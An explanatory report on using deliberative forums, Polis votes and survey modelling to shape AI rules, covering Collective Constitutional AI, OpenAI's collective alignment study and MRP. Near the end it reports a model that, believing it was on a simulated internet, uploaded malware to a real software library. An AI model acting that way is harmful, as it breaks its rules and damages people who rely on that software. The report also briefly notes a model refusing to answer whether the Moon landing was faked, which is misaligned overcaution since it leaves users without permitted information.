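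The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" also rose, from 34.0% to 49.6% in the United States and from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany, but only from 25.3% to 32.7% in Brazil. Brazilians did slightly worse afterwards on how chatbots work. The gains were modest, given that the briefing contained all the answers. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, so some of the change in opinion may have come from trying the technology at home.

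### AI agents and AI glasses, 2025

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from India and the United States to discuss AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. They discussed how people should use agents, where agents would be most valuable, and what safeguards they need. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash helped organise the forum. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but were more open to riskier uses if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking about it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they preferred this to having the agent guess from location or language. Both accounts describe participants'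 final views but not how much those views had changed.

An ordinary survey had already found similar caution. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten of more than a thousand respondents preferred AI systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if that made them slower. The forum drew on the survey's findings. On this point, deliberation may have affected people's general view less than their views on which safeguards would make riskier uses acceptable.

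Meta and the lab held another forum that month on AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on its 319 American participants gives these changes:

| Proposal | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses should always process my surroundings and decide by themselves when to record (opposed) | 54.7 | 72.7 |
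| I should control when they process my surroundings and record (in favour) | 72.5 | 85.5 |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use them there (in favour) | 62.7 | 80.4 |
| There should be no rules on using them in public (opposed) | 47.9 | 64.5 |
| People should decide for themselves how to use them in public, based on social norms (in favour) | 59.2 | 67.9 |

The last two rows are hard to turn into a policy. Most participants opposed no rules for public places, but even more wanted people to decide for themselves, and only 39% wanted governments to decide. They may have had social rules in mind, or expected the makers to build in some limits.

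Opposition to glasses that record without being prompted rose by 18 points, while support fell by only about 2, so most of the net increase came from people who had been in the middle or had no opinion. This suggests that the forum helped people form a view more often than it reversed one. The earlier forums provide firmer evidence because they had control groups. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2023 data, "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and hardly changed in the control group.

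Knowledge gains at the wearables forum were uneven. The share of participants who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models learn from rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%. Participants seem to have learned vocabulary better than how the systems work. The forum also had a control group, but the report compares it with the participants only before the event, so readers cannot tell how much of the change in opinion the forum caused.

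These forums have had little visible effect on the companies. After the forum on agents, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Meta said it hoped the forum would be a blueprint for further collaboration. Neither company named a product or policy it had changed as a result. They may have made changes later or in private, but a company's agreement with results that suit its existing plans is weak evidence that the forum influenced it.

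### Who influences whom

Critics of deliberation have long worried that confident and educated people dominate it. A cap on speaking turns prevents long speeches, and private prompts encourage quiet members without embarrassing them. However, early tests led the Stanford platform's designers to choose a simple visible queue over a weighted one that shared turns slightly more equally but was harder to understand.

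Even so, many people stay silent. Goyal and colleagues examined transcripts from a 2021 forum in which 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 groups. On an average proposal, 28% of a group's members said nothing. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each statement as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When the average statement scored one point higher, the group's opinion moved 1.6 points further towards support on the 0–10 scale. The opinions of members who had said nothing on that proposal moved 1.2 points further.

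So silent members tended to move with the speakers. They may have listened and found the arguments convincing, which is partly what deliberation is for. But if a silent member had a good objection, the rest of the group never heard it. The study also can't show that the speeches caused the change. A persuasive briefing could have led some people to speak in favour of a proposal and others to change their minds without speaking.

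Equal speaking time wouldn't produce equal influence. In a discussion of euthanasia, 45 seconds from a nurse who has cared for dying patients will probably influence people more than 45 seconds from someone who has never thought about it. That seems reasonable if the nurse's experience persuades them, but less so if the nurse merely sounds professional. Researchers can't tell from a record of speaking times which of these happened.

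### Convergence without good reasons

Another worry is that people in a group drift towards its average out of politeness or a wish to fit in. Goyal and colleagues tested this with the 2023 chatbot forum and an earlier Meta forum, held in 32 countries in 2022, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. If three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 and simply drift together, they might end at 3.5, 5 and 6.5. They have converged, but the person who liked the proposal least still likes it least. If they reconsider the arguments separately, the order may change. A statistic called Kendall's τ captures this:

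τ = share of pairs of people who stay in the same order − share who swap

The rank correlation τ equals 1 if nobody changes places between the first and second sets of answers, and is around 0 if the two sets are unrelated. In 2022, the median τ over 71 questions was 0.25 for participants and 0.30 for the control group. In 2023, the median over 44 questions was 0.33 for participants and 0.39 for the control group. Participants swapped places more than controls did on over 90% of the questions in both forums, which is hard to explain if deliberation only pulled everyone towards the middle.

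The difference between the forums and the control group is very consistent but small. A τ of 0.30 means that 35% of pairs in the control group swapped places without any deliberation, and the forums added only two or three pairs in every hundred. Most of the reordering therefore reflects how unstable people's answers are from one survey to the next. Reordering also doesn't prove careful thought, since random answers would produce even more of it.

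Deliberation did not always bring people's opinions closer together. In the 2022 forum, the spread of opinion among participants narrowed on 43 of 71 questions and widened on the other 28. In the control group, which did not deliberate, it narrowed on 69. In 2023 it narrowed on most questions in both groups. But divisions can grow without showing up in averages, and Chang and colleagues found one between Brazilian men and women over whether chatbots should be humanlike. Before the forum, 59.9% of men and 52.7% of women were in favour. Afterwards, 62.7% of men and 48.8% of women were, so the gap almost doubled.

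The effect of deliberation probably also depends on the subject. *DeliberationBench* reports that deliberative polls can considerably reduce polarisation on complex policy questions, but not on symbolic ones tied to identity. Euthanasia has elements of both. A forum might bring people closer on whether an assistant should explain the law, but not on whether it should describe assisted dying as a legitimate choice.

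It is harder to tell whether people change their minds for good reasons. In the 2021 transcripts, opinions shifted more when speakers who supported a proposal justified what they said, while new ideas made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that well-reasoned arguments persuade. But they measured justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, so a moving story about a relative's death would score well even if that death was not typical.

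### The organisers' power and the life of the results

Participants judge proposals that someone else chooses. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and participants in the wearables forum were asked who should control what AI glasses record, not whether companies should sell glasses that can record strangers. A company could hold a fair discussion of every question on its agenda but leave out the one that would harm it most.

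The usual safeguards are outside review of the briefing and experts who disagree with one another. The reviewers for the forum on agents included academics, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. Some of them also sat on the expert panels, so participants who doubted the briefing might have been questioning the people who had approved it. Taking the agenda from an outside source can also reduce the organisers' control. The proposals for the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, came from a Colorado law on automated decisions.

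Few participants seem to have felt manipulated. Over 90% of the Americans at the wearables forum agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part. But 20% thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, a sizeable minority for software meant to be strictly neutral. People also can't easily notice an argument or option that the briefing left out.

It is also unclear whether new opinions last. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research that found lasting reductions in hostility between political opponents after deliberation. That is encouraging, but it concerns feelings about other people, and opinions on whether a chatbot may use old conversations might not last in the same way. The second survey in the AI forums came soon after the event, so it could not measure long-term change.

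If participants' changes of opinion fade after the deliberation, how much this matters depends on the cause. If people have forgotten the facts, a developer could still rely on the judgement they made while they had those facts in mind, just as a jury's verdict does not become wrong when the jurors forget the evidence. But if participants returned to their old views because the mood of the weekend had worn off, the second survey would have measured that mood. A third survey some months later, with a few questions about the reasons people remember, could help to distinguish these two causes.

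### AI mediation

Software like Stanford's manages the conversation without contributing to its content. Other systems write some of the content themselves. The best-known early example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It tries to find a statement that a divided group can endorse:

1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question.
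2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. Members choose among these and write criticisms of the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

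In the experiments, participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and they were less divided at the end than at the start. It also took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Participants deliberated without speaking to one another, however. The election in step 4 also relies on inferred preferences, though these come from what each person has just written rather than from demographic data. People can reject the result, but a poor prediction could still remove a draft before anyone sees it.

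After the first round, the statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them. After the criticisms, they gave minority views somewhat more weight than that. Enríquez and colleagues recommend using AI to summarise thousands of contributions, as one way to help people deliberate without making judgements for them. But they acknowledge that ordinary summaries by language models often under-represent minority viewpoints, which are also scarce in the text that models learn from.

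Suppose 6 of 100 people discussing euthanasia are disabled, and all 6 fear that doctors would press them to consider it. A summary of the main themes might omit this fear because few people raised it, making the group seem more united than it was. The Habermas Machine partly guards against this by counting every member's predicted ranking in its election. But this safeguard depends on the accuracy of the predictions, which may be lower for people who write in non-standard English or another language.

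AI can also influence people before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared groups whose members first reflected on an issue with an AI guide, did a static version of the exercise, or did neither. Individuals' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all three conditions, but the most extreme members of a group moved closer together during discussion when they had prepared with the AI. Either better understanding of the other side or an AI that nudged everyone in the same direction would produce this result, and the size of the convergence doesn't show which happened.

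### Current opinion and considered opinion

In the first survey on AI glasses, 55% of the American participants opposed glasses that decide for themselves when to record. After the forum, 73% did. Even a perfect prediction of the first survey's results would therefore have been 18 points away from what the same people thought after deliberating. More data from ordinary surveys would not close that gap, because those surveys measure what people think without deliberation.

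The right figure for a developer to use depends on the decision. Current opinion better predicts whether people will buy the glasses, because hardly any buyers will have attended a forum. The case for asking people what they think after they have heard the objections is stronger when the decision is about a rule on recording strangers.

Deliberation will often change people's judgements only a little. In the chatbot forum, 114 of the 144 comparisons showed no significant effect, although with groups of a few hundred people, a shift of less than about 0.4 points could easily go undetected. On questions like these, Meta might have learned nearly as much from a good survey, with far less effort. But it is hard to know in advance which questions deliberation will affect, and simulation has not yet solved this problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 AI agents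 from the survey records of people in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the real panel's initial opinions or how those opinions later changed.

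## Turning public judgements into rules for a model

A deliberative poll produces percentages. Before anyone can train a model on the finding that 73% of participants opposed something, someone has to turn it into a written principle or a set of ranked replies, which involves many choices that participants never see.

For two exercises, published records cover most of the steps from public answers to a model or its rules. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the first in 2023, and OpenAI ran the second in 2025. About 1,000 people took part in each. Neither exercise involved deliberation. Participants voted on statements or ranked replies without discussing them with each other, so their answers are closer to current opinion than to considered opinion.

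### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow, then trained a model on the result. Their paper, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), describes each stage and lists many of their judgement calls.

A survey company recruited a sample that matched American adults on age, gender, income and geography. Huang and colleagues could not also match on race, because they depended on the company's demographic categories. They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, since pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of junk submissions. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure implies that the filter excluded at least two in five adults, who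 may well have had different worries about AI.

Participants used Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions from large groups. Its developers began work on it in 2012, and Taiwan, Singapore and Finland have adopted it nationally. Users read a short statement, vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and move on to another, without replying to each other. In this exercise, people who had cast 30 votes could add statements for others to vote on. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

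*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) warns that the people who run a Polis conversation can silence some voices or bias the results. They can do this at two main points. The first is when they write "seed statements", which give early participants something to vote on. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 of them, because people in pilots without seeds had often been confused. Seven were based on Anthropic's existing constitution. The researchers think the seeds probably had little effect among so many statements. Even so, participants voted for at least three that reached the final text almost unchanged, though staff had raised these ideas and chosen the words. These seeds said that the AI should be as helpful as possible, should not be threatening or aggressive, and should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty.

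The second opportunity is moderation. Staff removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and reworded others so they could be kept. This left 275, about a quarter of the number submitted. Most of these grounds for removal are uncontroversial, but relevance can be a matter of opinion. The researchers excluded a statement that AI should report illegal activity because their model, a 2023 chatbot, could not report anything. An assistant that can send emails could report a crime, and members of the public might care a great deal about whether it should.

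### Support across opinion groups

Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote, without using demographic data. It places people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into clusters. In this exercise there were two clusters, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement then gets a score called *group-aware consensus*:

score = product over all groups of (agreements in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

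Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. The added 1 and 2 keep a very small number of votes from producing an extreme estimate. For example, if a group's only vote is in favour, the estimate is two-thirds instead of 100%.

Suppose statement A is that an assistant should refuse to discuss euthanasia, and statement B is that it should explain the law and the main arguments.

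| | Agree, group 1 (300 votes) | Agree, group 2 (100 votes) | Total in favour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 270 | 20 | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 271/302 × 21/102 = 0.18 |
| Statement B | 195 | 60 | 255 of 400 (63.8%) | 196/302 × 61/102 = 0.39 |

B has twice A's score despite having 35 fewer votes, because most of group 2 rejects A. Multiplying the fractions prevents strong support in one group from making up for very weak support in another, however large the first group is.

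The law paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The score solves this problem only for minorities large and distinctive enough to form a cluster. Suppose that disabled people make up 5% of participants, all belong to a cluster containing a third of participants, and all oppose a statement about assisted dying that everyone else supports. Support is then 85% in their cluster and 100% in the other, so the statement scores about 0.85, which would have been enough for it to enter the constitution in 2023.

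The cut-off in that exercise was 0.723, which with two groups requires about 85% support in each. It came from the length of Anthropic's own constitution. Staff counted 95 distinct ideas in that document, then took the public's statements from the highest score down until they also had 95. They wanted the two texts to be similar in length so that the same training method would work for both, and they acknowledge that no cut-off was the correct one.

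Such a high threshold excludes divisive statements. In the example above, neither A nor B would have qualified, and a model would have had to answer questions about euthanasia from more general principles. The statements that did qualify tended to be hard to oppose, such as that an AI should be respectful. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes, and they suggest that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. However, they point out that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Two people can both vote for balance even if one thinks a balanced answer on euthanasia must include religious objections and the other thinks it should stick to medicine and law.

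### From statements to training

Staff then edited the winning statements by hand. Two people separately split them into distinct ideas, three people separately merged the duplicates, and each team settled its differences by consensus. For example, ten statements about bias and objectivity became four.

Merging prevented an idea from gaining influence just because several people had submitted it independently. But it also removed a sign of what people cared about most. Anthropic's constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". Repetition matters because this kind of training picks a principle at random for each comparison, so it picks repeated ideas more often. The researchers also gave every principle in the public text the same weight, whether it had barely passed the cut-off or had almost unanimous support.

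The last edit turned each statement into an instruction for choosing between two replies. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This changed the meaning of prohibitions more than that of ideals. Participants had said that AI should never control humans, which became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". If both replies break the rule, training still favours the milder one. The public's text also gave no guidance on conflicts between principles, so the model had to resolve them.

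About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. Anthropic trained one model on each text and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. The table gives some of the results. The last two rows come from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply. A gap of 22 points means people would pick the higher-scoring model's reply about 53% of the time.

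| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics test (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The difference in helpfulness was within the margin of error, and the difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant. The paper calls the second measure harmlessness in the text but harmfulness in the table, so it is unclear which model the raters considered safer. Either way, the public's principles did not make the model noticeably less capable or useful.

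The clearest improvement was on a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was particularly large for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain this. The emphasis on impartiality may have helped in every category, because the right answer to many of these questions is that there is no way to tell. Each constitution had only one training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

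On a test of how closely a model's answers match Americans' political opinions, the public's model scored 2 to 3 points lower than the standard one for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, as its principles on impartiality would suggest. So training a model on what people said they wanted from an AI made the opinions it expressed less like theirs. Training it to match political views inferred from data about the public would have had the opposite effect.

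The public's model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why the scientific consensus is that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Examples like this suggest the text changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. They don't show how reliably the model followed any given principle, which the researchers had no way to measure. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing AI constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated this.

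### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI started from its existing rules and looked for places where the public disagreed. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their answers in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of judgement. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, gave reasons, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.

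Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI gave the Spec to a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, and asked it to rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was particularly high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

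The 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, which leaves a lot to interpretation, so it isn't a measure of public approval of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences. The ranker might therefore have agreed with people fairly often without consulting the Spec. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much of the agreement depended on the text, but the study reports no such comparison.

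OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules:

- In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then applied each proposal, and the system kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'.
- In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. A model then judged whether participants' written reasons supported each one.

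The researcher sometimes noticed things that the automated system missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a person couldn't read everything with many more participants. The automated system could, although its proposals depend on how the ranker interprets the Spec and could change with a different model.

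The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey didn't cover. OpenAI says that it was less likely to adopt a change the higher up the Spec's hierarchy of rules it would apply. *Collective alignment* reports that the company adopted some changes, put off others and rejected others. Two secondary accounts describe the main ones. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, one adopted change made clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as the content doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) agrees with it about two requests that OpenAI did not adopt:

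- Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI declined because of the risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale.
- A large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already leaned towards allowing this, but put it off until it had done more work on safeguards.

In these examples, the company accepted a clarification of existing policy and held back on the changes that would have altered what the model does. The decisions may still have been right. OpenAI's reviewers considered the risk of a campaign that sends a different leaflet to each of ten million voters, which someone judging one tailored leaflet has no particular reason to think about. However, OpenAI could have explained that risk to participants and asked them again, as a citizens' assembly routinely would. Their answers would have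 shown whether the public still disagreed with the company after hearing its best argument.

OpenAI acknowledges such limits, listing the small sample, the English requirement, its own choice of prompts and the lack of time for deliberation. It never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also says that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts hard to interpret.

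### CoVal

Participants in the 2025 study also rated criteria for a good answer. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these criteria and ratings into a public dataset meant to record why people prefer one reply to another. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add and rate their own. Language models filtered out criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

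The full version keeps all of these, including criteria that conflict. To score a reply, it adds up the following quantity for each criterion that the reply meets, then divides by the highest achievable score:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion with an average rating of 6 from 16 people contributes 12, which is 6 times the fourth root of 16. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 contributes 10. Using the fourth root keeps criteria rated by many people from dominating the rest. But participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so each participant-written criterion has only its author's rating, while several people may have rated a ready-made one. A participant's good idea therefore couldn't win wider support the way it could have on Polis.

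A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. A language model does most of the merging and rewriting, and people review the results. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgemental tone, but the core version includes neither. The model should instead warn of the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women leaders and not encourage men-only advertising. These instructions are sensible, but they leave open whether an assistant should express moral disapproval, the question on which participants' answers conflicted. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

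In a test of the scores on 140 of the prompts, 982 people (685 from the original study and 297 newcomers) each ranked three replies: the original favourite, a rewrite that used the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. Given any two replies, a person preferred the one with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the whole group's average ranking better, putting 75% of pairs in the right order with the full version and 76% with the core version.

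The gap between 60% and 75% is expected when people disagree, because averaging cancels out many individual differences. The criteria therefore describe the group considerably better than they describe any one member. Both rewrites also started from the original favourite, so the three replies may often have taken much the same position. This makes the test better evidence that the criteria can identify the better version of an answer than that they can decide between opposing answers. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a tool for measuring models and studying disagreement, and they stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

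### Who made the decisions

The table shows who made the main decisions once the participants had been recruited.

| Decision | Collective Constitutional AI | Changes to the Model Spec | CoVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people responded to | Staff at first, then participants | Staff and models | Staff and models |
| Which contributions to leave out | Staff | Staff or a model | Models |
| How much support was enough | Staff | Staff | Staff |
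| How to word the result | Staff | Staff and models | Models, with human review |
| What to do about conflicts | The trained model | Staff | Models, with human review |

Editors have to use some discretion, because a thousand people can't jointly edit a document by voting on separate sentences, and someone has to remove the spam. But many small choices, each reasonable, could add up to a text that reflects the editors' views as much as the participants'.

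Huang and colleagues released their data and suggest testing how sensitive the results are to decisions like theirs. Two teams could separately moderate and edit the same 1,127 statements, and comparing their constitutions would show how much depends on the editor. Developers could also show the participants the finished text, ideally with examples of how a model trained on it behaves. This would catch edits that looked faithful but changed the meaning, and it would cost much less than the original exercise.

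Replacing staff with language models saves labour, but it makes the choices harder to question. An editor can explain why two statements count as duplicates, while a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its decision. If the same model filters the contributions, drafts the rule and judges whether the rule fits, a single bias can affect all three steps.

### The documents in force in late 2026

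As of late 2026, public input has at most an advisory role in the main published documents. Anthropic included one principle from the 2023 exercise, on respect for disability rights, in the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. But in January 2026 the company replaced its list of separate principles with a long explanation of how it wants Claude to think and behave. VICE's *Claude's Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's in-house philosopher, Amanda Askell, was the main author, with contributions from Joe Carlsmith, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky.

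More than a dozen outsiders reviewed Anthropic's constitution for Claude, including law lecturers, a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity*. Expert reviewers can spot errors and bring in other traditions of thought, but they are not a cross-section of the public. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said that Anthropic had openly acknowledged that its constitution does not flow from the governed. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi points out that the document doesn't specify who must approve changes. The post suggests that Anthropic should at least consult Askell and the latest Claude model, and say publicly if it overrules either, though this would still give the public no role beyond finding out afterwards.

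OpenAI has a more regular channel for public views. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said the company wanted to consider much broader public input in future, and the collective alignment study followed that August. By March 2026, OpenAI listed public issues and feedback among four recurring sources of changes to the Spec. The others were problems that staff find during development, changes in safety policy, and new products and capabilities.

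OpenAI published the latest version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. It has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it reorganised the document because its models are becoming more capable and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI still writes the document and sets the limits, but the company has invited the public to comment on the values and the trade-offs between them. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the absolute prohibitions are unchanged and the order of authority is fundamentally the same.

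The October version also leaves more to individual users. OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that the right style depends on each person's language, culture and preferences. The more the model adapts to each user, the fewer defaults the public needs to agree on. But adapting to users works better for tone than for substance, because the model must still approach questions objectively by default and should take a side only if a user explicitly asks. So the answer most people get about euthanasia will still depend on what OpenAI means by objectivity.

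A rule written by the public would also be effective only when the model followed it. Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's internal think tank told the Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution 100% of the time. In one case, the company's Mythos 5 model wrongly concluded that it was using a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library, which arguably broke one of the constitution's absolute rules.

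Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes letting citizens decide rather than only consulting them. A randomly selected council of 100 Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three from a pool of finished constitutions. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would assess how models trained on each constitution behave. This would avoid much of the editing that shaped the 2023 and 2025 results, because the council would choose complete texts and could see their effects, but it would give the drafters more influence. AI companies and research organisations could submit constitutions directly, while a proposal from the general public would need at least 100,000 signatures.

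## Estimating values from demographic records

Assemblies, forums and votes on principles all take up people's time, and every new question takes up more. A census already covers nearly everyone, but it records people's attributes rather than their values. An analyst who reads that a woman is 70, widowed and living in Leeds cannot tell from this how she wants an AI assistant to discuss euthanasia. Any estimate of the public's values therefore requires answers from at least some people.

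### Poststratification

Suppose a developer is considering a rule that its assistant must never give a verdict on euthanasia. The developer runs an online survey, and young people are much more likely to respond than old people.

| Age group | Share of population | Share of sample | Support for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 35 to 64 | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 65 or over | 20% | 10% | 30% |

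In the sample as a whole, support is 51%, a narrow majority. Poststratification takes the estimate for each group, or cell, and weights it by the group's real size:

estimated support = sum over cells of (population share × estimated support in the cell)

Here that is 0.30 × 60% + 0.50 × 45% + 0.20 × 30% = 46.5%, so the rule no longer has majority support, although nobody changed their answer.

The correction works only if the people who answered are typical of their cell. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) calls this assumption untestable. Suppose older people who support the rule are twice as likely to respond as older people who oppose it. If true support among them is 30%, the survey will show 46%, and the overall estimate will rise to 49.7%. A larger survey would have the same error. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) cites a large survey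 from the 2024 US election in which Trump voters were still under-represented after the sample had been matched to the population. Quotas for assemblies have the same weakness.

### How sparse cells borrow strength

Three age groups are a crude description of a country. If an analyst uses three age groups, two sexes, four levels of education and 12 regions, there are 288 cells, and a survey of 1,000 people has only three or four respondents in each on average. Some cells will be empty. The usual solution is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which replaces the raw average in each cell with a prediction:

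1. The analyst fits a model in which a cell's support, p, depends on a baseline and an adjustment for each attribute: log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + age + sex + education + region. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.
2. The model treats the adjustments for the 12 regions as draws from a single bell curve, and estimates from the data how wide the curve is. It does the same for the other attributes with several categories. If regions differ little, it pulls each region's adjustment close to zero.
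3. The model predicts support in every cell, including the empty ones.
4. The analyst weights the predictions by the census counts, using the formula above.

Researchers say that a sparse cell "borrows strength" from similar cells. A simplified formula shows the effect:

cell estimate = (n × average in the cell + k × average in similar cells) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of respondents in the cell, and k is larger when similar cells tend to agree. Suppose k is 16 and support in similar cells is 50%. If all four respondents in a cell support the rule, the estimate is 60%. If a cell has 400 respondents and 70% support the rule, the estimate is 69%, because the cell has enough data to outweigh the similar cells.

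Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, drew small samples from a Korean survey of media use to estimate the full survey's results for 14 groups defined by age and sex. A multilevel model did as well with 100 respondents as simple group averages did with about 400. However, the model's margins of error were too narrow, and increasingly so in larger samples. The survey asked about habits such as watching YouTube, which probably depend on age more than most moral views do. Kim cites earlier research on 89 issues in which MRP's advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample.

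### The Xbox poll

The standard demonstration of MRP is a poll on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) analysed the answers of 345,858 people. Of these respondents, 93% were men and 65% were under 30, compared with 47% and 19% of voters in the exit poll. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

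Wang and colleagues divided the electorate by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote into 176,256 cells, with about two respondents per cell. One multilevel model estimated how likely the people in each cell were to support either main candidate, and a second estimated the share of those supporters who would choose Barack Obama. On the day before the election, the weighted estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of Obama's share of the two-party vote. The median error across the states and the District of Columbia was 1.8 points. Even for women aged 65 or over, who were very rare on Xbox, the estimate of 49.5% was only one point above the exit poll's 48.5%.

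A badly skewed sample can produce a good estimate, but this one had two unusual advantages. It was so large that the 7% of respondents who were women still numbered about 24,000. The model also had data on each person's party, ideology and last vote, and someone who voted for Obama in 2008 was likely to do so again. A developer asking what people think of a rule for chatbots has no comparable past vote to draw on.

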